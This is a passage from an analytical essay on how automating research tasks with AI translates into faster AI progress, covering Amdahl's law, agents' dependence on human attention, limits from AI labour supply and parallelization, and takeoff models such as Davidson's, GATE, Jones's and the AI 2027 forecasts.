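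After allowing for all the objections, Kwa estimates the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5 and thinks it is probably above two. Any help AI gives outside coding would raise it. Two seems a less secure lower limit than Kwa suggests, because the discounts for wordy code and low-value code multiply, and Anthropic has not published enough to measure either. The case against the strict form of Amdahl's law is stronger, because even Rush's figure of 2.5 times as much real code is slightly above the twofold limit that applies if coding took half the time.

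### Human attention as the remaining limit

Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Park. The study counted sessions that employees had started themselves, added up the time of agents working in parallel and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. It assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week.

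If an hour of agent time could replace an hour of a researcher's time on any task, 19 agent hours for each human hour would make research 20 times as productive. Kwa's estimate is far lower. An agent hour may be worth much less than a researcher's hour, or extra agent hours may add little while people are still needed for the other tasks.

The study points to the second explanation. Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents produce. According to Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, an engineer or researcher reading 250 words a minute would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in one week. A week has only 168 hours, so they must leave most of the output unread.

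Idle time for agents is not necessarily wasteful. A person who supervises ten agents can be busy all day while each agent waits most of the time. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If agent time is cheap, a laboratory may sensibly let agents wait to save its researchers' time.

Supervising agents also creates new tasks, such as planning for them, reviewing their output and building tools to monitor them. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that its share of employees' sessions with Claude rose from 10% to 22%. Technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth may explain some of that increase, but we would also expect it if people have moved from writing code to deciding what to write.

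If human effort grows in proportion to the task, as Liang argues, better agents may not remove this limit. Liang models a task as many small decisions. Some are novel, meaning that the agent cannot predict what the person wants. People have to specify these novel decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide the job into pieces.

Better agents reduce the effort people spend per decision. In Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort. People spend an average of 0.84 units per decision with an ordinary agent, and 0.36 with an agent that makes fewer mistakes and catches most of them itself. But with either agent, doubling the size of the task doubles the effort.

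Human effort stops growing with the size of the task only when the agent needs none of the four kinds of help. Removing three of them reduces human effort but leaves it proportional to the size of the task. Liang's model therefore has no gradual transition from supervised work to work that runs without people. In this respect it resembles Amdahl's curve, which rises suddenly at the end.

Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth follows from the assumptions, and describes several ways those assumptions could fail. Automatic tests can replace human checking where correctness is easy to define. One general instruction can settle many smaller decisions. Liang thinks the model will most likely fail eventually because agents learn what a person wants while they work. Human effort could then grow much more slowly than the task.

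Anthropic's employees are already trying to get around the limit by having agents review other agents' work and sort their requests for attention. The sorting does not yet work well. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein says this is because the agents have a poor idea of what the engineer is trying to do at that moment, so they cannot judge when to interrupt.

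Making an agent faster would not help much when it spends most of a session waiting for a person. If it works for 20% of the session and waits for the other 80%, making its work instantaneous would shorten the session by only 20%.

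## Do faster AI systems and more copies smooth the curve?

Making AI agents faster helps little when they spend most of their time waiting for people, but it helps more as the share of work that only people can do shrinks. The table uses the full version of Amdahl's formula, S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s), for AI that does automated tasks 2, 10 or 100 times as fast as people did.

| Automated share (f) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Instant |
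|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Raising s from 10 to 100 makes the laboratory 9% faster when AI does half the work, but more than five times as fast when AI does 99% of it.

Faster AI makes the late part of the curve steeper but hardly changes the early part. The slope is (1 − 1/s) × S², where S is the overall speedup and s is the speedup on automated tasks. Before any research is automated, S is 1, so the slope is 0.9 if s is 10 and 0.99 if s is 100. At full automation S equals s, so the slope is s(s − 1), which is 90 for the slower AI and 9,900 for the faster one.

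The speedup curve rises less steeply near full automation when AI is slower. If AI does the automated work twice as fast as humans (s = 2), automating the last percentage point of the work adds 0.02 to the speedup, whereas it adds 50 if s is 100.

AI will probably get faster while it takes over more tasks, and each change makes the other more valuable. Suppose a laboratory has automated 90% of its work with s = 10, for a speedup of 5.3. Automating 99% at the same AI speed would raise the speedup to 9.2, and so would making the AI ten times faster with automation still at 90%. Both changes together would raise it to 50.

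The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. At f = 0.9 and s = 10, a project that used to take 100 hours needs ten hours of human work and nine of AI work, so it takes 19 hours. But the researcher could start another project while the AI works. The laboratory would then finish a project every ten hours, a speedup of ten rather than 5.3, though each project would still take 19 hours. For a laboratory with many projects, total output depends on how much work its AI systems can do in total.

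### When the supply of AI labour runs out

Let L be the number of researchers and X the AI labour available, counted in researcher-equivalents. Suppose that people can move freely between tasks and that σ = 0, as in the strict law.

Without AI, L researchers produce L units of research. Once AI can do a share f of the work, each unit needs only 1 − f of human labour, so the same researchers can support L/(1 − f) units. Those units also need f × L/(1 − f) of AI labour in total. As long as the supply of AI labour, X, is at least that large, the speedup is 1/(1 − f), as before, and any extra AI labour goes unused.

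AI labour runs out when f × L/(1 − f) equals X, which happens at f = X/(L + X). Beyond that share, there isn't enough AI labour to match the pace of the people doing the other tasks, so some of them go back to tasks that AI can also do. All human and AI labour is then in use, for a total of L + X. The speedup is (L + X)/L, or 1 + X/L, and it stays there no matter how many more tasks AI learns to do.

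Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers (L) and AI labour equivalent to another 1,000 (X), so X is 10L. The curve then stops rising at 91% automation, where the speedup is 11-fold.

| Automated share | AI labour in use | People on human-only tasks | People on automated tasks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 400 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| 91% | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 11 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 55 | 45 | 11 |
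| 99% | 1,000 | 11 | 89 | 11 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 11 |

Once 91% of tasks are automated, automating more spreads the same AI labour more thinly. When AI learns a task that only people could do, it has to take time from other tasks to do it. The person it replaces moves to those other tasks, and the total amount of work done stays the same.

The supply of AI labour therefore determines how much of the steep part of Amdahl's curve a laboratory climbs. If AI labour only equals human labour, the laboratory stops at 50% automation and a speedup of two, before most of the steep climb. If it has 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, it continues along the same curve to 99% automation and a speedup of 101.

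Tadepalli derives the same cut-off and maximum for any σ between zero and one. With X = 10L and half the work automated, the speedup is about 4.3 at σ = 0.61, compared with 2 under the strict Amdahl law. The maximum is still 11 in both cases.

X depends on how much compute the laboratory uses to run its AI systems and on how much work those systems do per unit of compute. Tadepalli counts better quality on the same task as more labour, so an AI that writes better code for the same compute adds to X. Such gains raise the maximum speedup, and they are part of the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. If X doubles from 10L to 20L, the curve keeps rising until 95% automation, where the speedup is 21. At 50% automation, the doubling does not change the speedup under the strict law, because nine tenths of the AI labour was already idle.

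### Why copies are worth less than speed

X counts ten copies working at human speed the same as one AI working ten times as fast. The two are equally useful for work that splits into independent tasks, such as labelling a million images. In research, two copies may make the same discovery, and the second adds nothing. The fast AI finishes each attempt before it starts the next, so it can use what it learned from the earlier ones.

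Growth models usually allow for duplicated work by making progress proportional to research labour raised to a power, λ. Ten times the researchers make progress ten times as fast if λ is 1, about five times as fast if λ is 0.7, and about 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.4. Tadepalli's model includes λ, but the data used to calibrate it cannot separate λ from how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With any λ above zero, enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The paper gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

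Trammell therefore adds a limit to the usual model. Research labour and equipment count as useful input only up to the amount that current methods can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Trammell calls these methods "parallelization technology". Examples include software that lets a team of AI agents share a project and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once.

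Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 10,000 AI copies working at human speed. If all of them could work together, the speedup would follow Amdahl's curve to about 99% automation and reach 101. If current methods let only 2,000 researchers, human or AI, work usefully at the same time, the speedup would stop rising at 95% automation, where it reaches 20. Another 10,000 copies would not help until the methods improved.

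Trammell gives two reasons to expect a limit of this kind in AI research:

- Experiments have steps that must follow one another. Each stage of a training run uses the results of the stage before. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes something like faster chips.
- Researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can find a million different things to do, learn from each other's results and combine them.

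Running every possible experiment at once would not get around the limit. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a ten-trillion-parameter model would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions. Light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that could store them all.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with everything the old ones know. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal, perhaps in one jump, but not remove it. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

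What happens after full automation then depends on how fast the limit rises:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The limit makes no difference, and progress explodes if the usual model says it will |
| Faster than technology as a whole, but slower than research inputs | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
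| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

Trammell does not estimate which row applies to AI research, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. In the past, researchers were usually scarcer than ways to use them, so historical growth rates reveal little about the limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises the same concern that estimates overstate progress if they simply scale up the number of researchers, and proposes assigning compute budgets at random.

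Some evidence comes from small teams. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as an organisation, with one agent in charge that could hire up to eight others. On a benchmark of difficult mathematical proofs, the organisation scored 39%, compared with 24% for a single agent. But most of its advantage came from doing more work. Across all the benchmarks, a single agent allowed to write as much as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain.

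The organisation reached similar average scores about three times as fast as the single agent. Nine agents that could divide the work perfectly would have been nine times as fast. Two other models without this training did worse in the same kind of organisation than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, which suggests that developers can improve teamwork.

Gains also vary with the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent by 21% on a programming-contest problem, but did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model, the only one of the paper's four tasks that involved AI research. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents made each one more efficient at first, but returns diminished as coordination overhead grew.

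Coordination need not take much computation. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), an agent that advised a group of automated researchers improved their progress while using about half a per cent or less of the tokens (the units of text that models process). This figure doesn't show how much duplicated work remained. None of these experiments used anywhere near the hundreds of thousands of copies in some forecasts.

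### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the effect of so many copies by asking what would happen if today's researchers were slower. The argument is mainly by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. They compare three imaginary companies, each with a total of ten million H100-years of compute (one H100-year is a year's use of a single Nvidia H100 chip).

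| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like today's median | Today's mix | All among the world's best |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after full automation, when its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people and do 50 years of work in one year.

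Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its own time to match all of SlowCorp's progress on algorithms. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should also progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why slowing researchers down would affect progress so much more than speeding them up.

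The comparison allows for duplication. NormalCorp has five times as many staff as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the two increases as about equally valuable, which amounts to a λ of 0.7 for the smaller one and 0.3 for the larger, so each counts for only about a threefold increase in speed. A 50-fold increase in how fast researchers think, by contrast, counts as the full 50-fold. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that AutomatedCorp has overcome the problem of copies that all think alike.

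They concede that the two steps may differ in other ways. People given only a week lose much of it getting started. Having a few excellent researchers may matter more than having many, and NormalCorp already has a few. SlowCorp would also have 625,000 chips per researcher, against NormalCorp's 2,500, and today's research methods would suit it badly. A company whose staff had always been that slow would have developed other methods. Some of SlowCorp's trouble therefore comes from the sudden change, which makes extra labour look more valuable than it is.

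A more serious objection is that experiments take computing time, however fast the researchers think. Suppose an improvement takes NormalCorp 20 days of thinking and coding, followed by ten days of running experiments. If its staff were 50 times slower, the same improvement would take 1,010 days, or 34 times as long. If they were 50 times faster, it would take 10.4 days, a speedup of only 2.9. Amdahl's law applies again, with the running time of experiments in place of human work, so going from slow to normal staff speeds up research far more than going from normal to fast staff.

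Greenblatt and Lifland answer the objection that faster researchers would hardly help by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do but have similar amounts of compute. A company staffed by humans would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. The aliens might raise the same objection, and they would be wrong. Without evidence about where the gains from speed run out, we should not assume that they run out just above human speed.

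But we have some evidence, because a laboratory can measure how long its researchers think and how long its experiments run. The aliens would find that thinking took up nearly all their time. Faster researchers could shorten the ten days of running time, though, by choosing and designing their experiments better. If they halved it, the speedup in the example would be 5.6.

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how much faster progress would be with 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their estimates ranged from two to 20 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

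Some researchers expected larger gains from small experiments, because these usually take longer to code than to run. But small experiments can miss methods that work only on large models. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which helped GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

Total compute could also limit progress, even if every experiment were short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's compute. The answer depends on the σ between labour and compute, not the σ between research tasks. The last column below applies the same formula to 160 times as much labour, which is roughly AutomatedCorp's advantage in speed and numbers after allowing for duplication.

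| σ between labour and compute | Maximum speed of software progress | Speed with 160 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | about 6 times | about 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | about 7 times |
| 1 | no limit | about 13 times |

The σ estimate of about 0.7 comes from data on American manufacturing. Forethought's note gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1. Manufacturing studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of more workers, not faster or cleverer ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips.

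That would not help if progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two calculations. According to Forethought, the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of compute. If these experiments were essential, progress on algorithms should have slowed. This is a fair point against a strict limit, but growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have hidden a weaker one.

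Even without a compute limit, the table gives AutomatedCorp a speedup of 13, so reaching 20 would also require better researchers. The gain from better researchers could be large. Forethought's note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. AutomatedCorp would gain less, because NormalCorp already employs some of the best researchers. To reach 20, AutomatedCorp would need about another 1.6-fold gain from quality if σ is 1, and a threefold gain if σ is 0.83.

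## How do takeoff models turn the automated share into a speedup?

A speedup of 13 or 20 for AutomatedCorp applies to a company that has already automated everything. Forecasters also want to know how fast research goes before that point and how long it takes to get there, so they build takeoff models. These simulate the period from AI that does a modest part of research to AI that does all of it better than people.

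Every takeoff model needs a rule that converts automation into speed. Task-based models start from the share of the work AI can do and calculate the speedup with a formula like Amdahl's. Milestone models define a few kinds of AI system, such as one that can do all the coding, and assign a speed to each. Two models can give the same speed at full automation and still differ by a factor of two or three halfway to it.

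### Davidson's compute-centric model

Much of this modelling goes back to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Its central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute on the same chips.

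The model is a loop:

1. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do.
3. AI systems that can do research tasks add to research labour, so chips and algorithms improve faster.
4. These improvements raise effective compute again.

The link between effective compute and the automated share rests on two guesses that Davidson made in 2023. The first was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms, and the second was that training one able to do 20% of the tasks would take 10,000 times fewer. The model interpolates between these points. If the tasks were spread evenly between them, each tenfold increase in effective compute would automate another 20% of the work. Under the strict law, the first tenfold increase would raise the speedup from 1.25 to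 1.67, the second to 2.5 and the third to 5, and the fourth would remove the limit.

Davidson puts the speedup in AI research at about 1.3 with 20% of the work automated and 1.8 with 40%, slightly above the 1.25 and 1.67 given by a strict Amdahl's law. There is no single figure for full automation, because the speed then depends on how many AI systems the available chips can run. In the simulations, AI's help with research cut the time between 20% and 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson gave a 50% chance that going from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks in the whole economy would take less than three years.

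The automated share in this model differs a little from f, because Davidson weights tasks by what people are paid to do them. Suppose a laboratory's staff spend 50 hours coding at $100 an hour and 50 hours choosing experiments at $200 an hour. Coding accounts for half of the hours but only a third of the pay. If AI automates the lower-paid work first, a share based on pay will be lower than one based on hours.

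Davidson also distinguishes between tasks AI can "readily perform" and tasks it can fully automate. AI can readily perform a task if organisations could adapt their work to it within a year and profit from doing so. Full automation also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does the task, and this requirement grows as automation spreads. For example, if AI takes over email and the people who wrote the emails turn to coding, replacing all the coders takes more AI.

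The 10,000-fold gap is the weakest part of the model. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, which suggests that a small increase in scale could take AI from automating some tasks to automating all of them. But AI is much better at some tasks than others, such as those with plenty of training data, so it could automate 20% of the work long before the rest. If the gap is smaller, AI moves through the whole curve faster, including the flat part.

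### GATE and the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies a similar chain of steps to the world economy. The compute used to train and run AI systems determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. A website lets users change the model's assumptions, including how much compute full automation requires.

GATE models labour as a combination of tasks that can partly replace each other, with a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli borrowed for AI research. Users also choose whether the people whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force for good.

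That choice has a large effect on the speedup. The table applies the formula for σ to both cases, with unlimited AI labour.

| Automated share | Labour's output if people move | Labour's output if they leave |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | about 6 times | about 3 times |
| 90% | about 370 times | about 37 times |

Total output would grow less than this, because production also needs buildings, machines, and possibly resources in fixed supply, such as land.

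In GATE's feedback loop, automation makes the economy larger, and an imaginary planner reinvests part of the extra output in chips, hardware research and software research to maximize people's consumption over time. GATE does not provide a speedup for a laboratory with a fixed staff. A forecaster who wants to know how much faster Anthropic's researchers will work can borrow its assumptions about tasks, as Tadepalli did, but has to build the rest of the model.

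Epoch AI lists the fixed set of tasks among the model's limitations. Automation could create new tasks, and tasks could depend on each other in more complicated ways than a single σ can describe.

### Jones's model of a research budget

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, starts from a laboratory's budget instead of its time. The laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the most progress. The result depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive AI is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

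For a laboratory that begins with no machines, Jones's result is the formula for researcher uplift with one substitution:

u = [(1 − f) + f·C^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here u is the speedup per dollar of budget, and C is AI's cost advantage, the amount of a task a dollar buys from AI divided by the amount it buys from a researcher. C replaces the task speedup, s. If AI is ten times as fast as a person but costs ten times as much per hour, C is one and the laboratory gains nothing. When f is one, the laboratory is fully automated and u equals C.

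Jones describes the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter θ, where σ = 1/(1 − θ). The main examples use θ = −1, or σ = 0.5, a value taken from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones. That study estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with a median θ of about −1. The evidence comes from differences between the people on research teams, and nobody has shown that AI and people combine in the same way.

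Jones calls θ = −1 (σ = 0.5) the case of Amdahl's law, which can mislead readers because the two formulas give different speedups. With unlimited AI, Jones's speedup in this case is always the square of Amdahl's. If half the tasks are automated, for example, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of two and Jones's gives four.

Real laboratories already have machines, from microscopes to computers. Jones therefore assumes a starting point at which machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending. AI can then improve in two ways: it can raise the productivity of the machine tasks, and it can take over tasks that people still do. Jones's formula gives these speedups at σ = 0.5:

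| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Machine productivity unchanged | Ten times higher | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

In the last column, only the remaining human tasks limit progress. People account for two thirds of the original budget, so if AI takes over a quarter of their tasks, the tasks they keep originally cost half of the budget. At σ = 0.5, the speedup is 1/(0.5)², or 4.

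Research cannot speed up tenfold until AI has taken over slightly more than half of the human tasks, even with unlimited productivity on machine tasks. At 60%, a tenfold speedup requires AI to make machine tasks about 100 times as productive, and at 80% only ten times. Jones concludes that greatly widening the range of tasks AI can do will probably matter more than extraordinary ability at a few. For example, a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced thousands of times faster.

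Jones's starting value of one third for machines may not suit AI research. It comes from official statistics on research spending, where wages make up about two thirds. Leading AI laboratories spend a much larger share on chips, and a cleverer AI does not make a chip do more calculations per second. Jones considers a similar case, in which AI can improve only half of the machine tasks and takes over no human ones. Unlimited AI productivity then makes research only 1.44 times as fast, compared with 2.25 times in the table.

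### What the model gives for different sciences

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), of which Jones is a lead author, applies this approach to real fields of research. According to *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the study divides research into 7,262 tasks across 34 disciplines and draws on more than 200,000 research sessions with Claude and a survey of 528 scientists.

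Anthropic assumes that an AI agent costs $30 an hour and a researcher $95. Replacing one hour of a researcher's time takes 0.2 hours of an agent's, or $6, so C is about 16. The study then calculates research output in three scenarios:

| Field | Today's AI, widely adopted | Three quarters of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | about 7 times | 15–16 times |
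| Computer science | 1.96 times | almost 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

The figures of 15 to 16 are close to C, as expected when hardly any human work is left. Halving the price of AI would roughly double them. Chemistry gains less because about 40% of its research hours go on physical work. With C at 16 and 40% of the work still human, Jones's formula gives 3.3 at σ = 0.5, which is within the range 新智元 reports, while the strict form of Amdahl's law would give 2.3.

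Today's AI gives a much smaller speedup than σ = 0.5 would suggest. Anthropic estimates that AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours. If AI did 52% of the tasks entirely, the formula would give a speedup of 2.7, but no field's speedup is much above 2.

The explanation is probably that AI does part of many tasks. The study puts AI's contribution to a task at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human hours. Suppose AI saved 52% of the hours in every task. Each task would then cost about 51% of what it did before, including the price of the AI, and research would speed up by a factor of 1.95. The value of σ would make no difference, because no task would have become cheaper relative to another, so switching between tasks would gain nothing. Partial help spread evenly across tasks therefore gives Amdahl's flat early curve even if tasks can replace each other quite well.

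The scenarios depend on how Anthropic assigned these percentages. A language model compared pairs of tasks to judge which suited AI better, and the researchers matched the resulting ranking to levels of AI involvement from the survey. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, notes that the study presents its results as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

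The study weights tasks by researchers' hours, so its 15-fold gain for computer science, which includes AI research, does not imply a 15-fold increase in the pace of AI progress. A training run that takes three weeks and needs no attention adds nothing to those hours, though the laboratory still has to wait for it.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Most forecasters make a second conversion to account for compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calculates the speed of software progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour and compute are multiples of what the laboratory would otherwise have. The exponent of 0.55 means that 1% more research labour speeds up software progress by about 0.55%. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of progress.

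For an uplift of 3.5 with compute unchanged, the rule gives a speedup of 3.5^0.55, or about 2, which agrees with Kwa's estimate of the uplift needed to double the pace. Labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 give speedups from 1.5 to 2.4.

The rule also helps separate the effect of AI from the effect of buying chips. If the same laboratory triples its compute for experiments, the extra compute contributes a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, and software progress becomes about 3.3 times as fast. AI assistance accounts for only the factor of two. Someone who credited AI with the entire increase would conclude that researchers had become almost nine times as productive.

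The next table calculates researcher uplift from the strict form of Amdahl's law, assuming unlimited AI labour. Its last column uses Redwood Research's estimate that two thirds of AI progress comes from software.

| Automated share | Researcher uplift | Speed of software progress | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
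| 99% | 100 | 13 | 8.7 |

Converting researcher uplift into the speed of software progress makes the early curve even flatter and moves the steep part closer to full automation. Researcher uplift reaches 10 at 90% automation, but software progress doesn't become 10 times as fast until 98.5%. If we treat Anthropic's 16-fold gain in computer science as researcher uplift, software progress would be about 4.6 times as fast.

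Greenblatt's rule has no ceiling, so it becomes less plausible the further labour moves from its present level. It is a reasonable approximation for an uplift of two or three, even if compute sets a hard limit somewhere above that, but it is mostly a guess for an uplift in the thousands.

### The AI 2027 multipliers

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, came with a separate takeoff forecast that assigns a multiplier to each of several milestones. The multiplier is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI assistance than without it, so it corresponds to the speed of software progress in the table above. The last column here gives the researcher uplift that would produce each multiplier on fixed compute, calculated by applying Greenblatt's rule in reverse.

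| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Uplift that Greenblatt's rule would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | 5 | about 19 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, at least as well as the best people | 25 | about 350 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | All of AI research, far better than the best people | 250 | about 23,000 |

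The multiplier for the superhuman coder is higher than task-based models give. If coding is half of research and AI does it instantly, the strict law gives an uplift of two, and software progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. At σ = 0.5, the uplift is four and software progress is 2.1 times as fast. For an uplift of 19 at that σ, coding would have to make up 77% of research. A superhuman coder might also reduce the need for compute, for example by catching bugs before they ruin an expensive run. Greenblatt's rule leaves out this additional speedup when compute stays fixed.

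The multiplier of 25 is easier to compare with other estimates, because a superhuman AI researcher can automate the whole job. It is slightly above the 20 that Greenblatt and Lifland suggest for AutomatedCorp, and above the range of two to 20 from Forethought's interviews with researchers. The multiplier of 250 has no comparable support, because nobody has seen research by anyone far better than the best human researchers. The main argument for such a large number is that choosing better experiments could get much more out of the same compute.

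The three numbers are the forecasters' own estimates. *Pseudocode for the model*, an unfinished design document for a simulation by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes a more mechanical way to calculate the speedup from automation. It does not contain the three multipliers, but it shows where even a detailed model relies on judgment.

The simulation begins with 10,000 possible experiments. Each has a time for design, programming, running and analysis, and a gain in algorithmic efficiency if a team carries it out. Ten research teams pick from these experiments, and each team can run up to three at once. When a team finishes one, effective compute rises. A hand-written schedule then converts effective compute into a speedup for each stage except running.

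Suppose a typical experiment takes seven weeks of human work and three weeks to run. A team starts on its next experiment while the last one runs, so it finishes one every seven weeks. If AI made the human work instantaneous, the team could keep three experiments running at all times and finish one a week on average. Research would be seven times as fast, which is the most that speeding up the human work could achieve.

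Teams in the simulation can get past this limit by shortening runs through better monitoring or by choosing better experiments. A team with a "taste" of five picks, from five random experiments, the one with the largest gain for the time it takes, while a team with a taste of one runs whatever it draws. The cap of three experiments running at once also matters a great deal. According to the document, this cap should probably rise over time, but in the simulation it stays fixed.

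To turn multipliers into dates, the forecasters estimate how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divide by the multiplier for that period. If people would need ten years for a step, a constant multiplier of 25 would shorten it to about five months. Errors in the two estimates can offset each other, because a forecaster who doubles both the human time and the multiplier gets the same date.

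### The AI Futures Project's later forecasts

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a model that calculates the speed of research at each point instead of assigning speeds to milestones. The model combines human and AI labour to get a total amount of coding. It combines this coding with compute to get the number of experiments a laboratory can run, and multiplies that number by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In this model, AI first automates coding and later improves on human taste.

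The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. The project attributed the delay mostly to smaller expected speedups before full automation. The early part of the curve had become flatter, though the forecasters had not become much more pessimistic about what AI could eventually do.

The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 moved the dates earlier instead. All its authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory. That estimate directly affects the dates because they depend on how fast research goes before full automation.

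Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion avoids part of this problem by taking the speed at full automation as an input. It assumes that software progress is then initially about eight times as fast as before, with a plausible range of two to 32. Under Greenblatt's rule, an eightfold speedup requires an uplift of about 44. The range covers both the view that compute is a severe limit and the *AI 2027* multiplier of 25. Because the initial speed is an assumption, the simulation is not evidence for it.

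### Which assumptions make the early curve flat

A milestone model still needs speeds for the points between milestones. The *AI 2027* forecasts assumed that the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each equal step of progress. Halfway between unassisted research (a multiplier of 1) and a superhuman coder (a multiplier of 5), the multiplier would be √5, or about 2.2.

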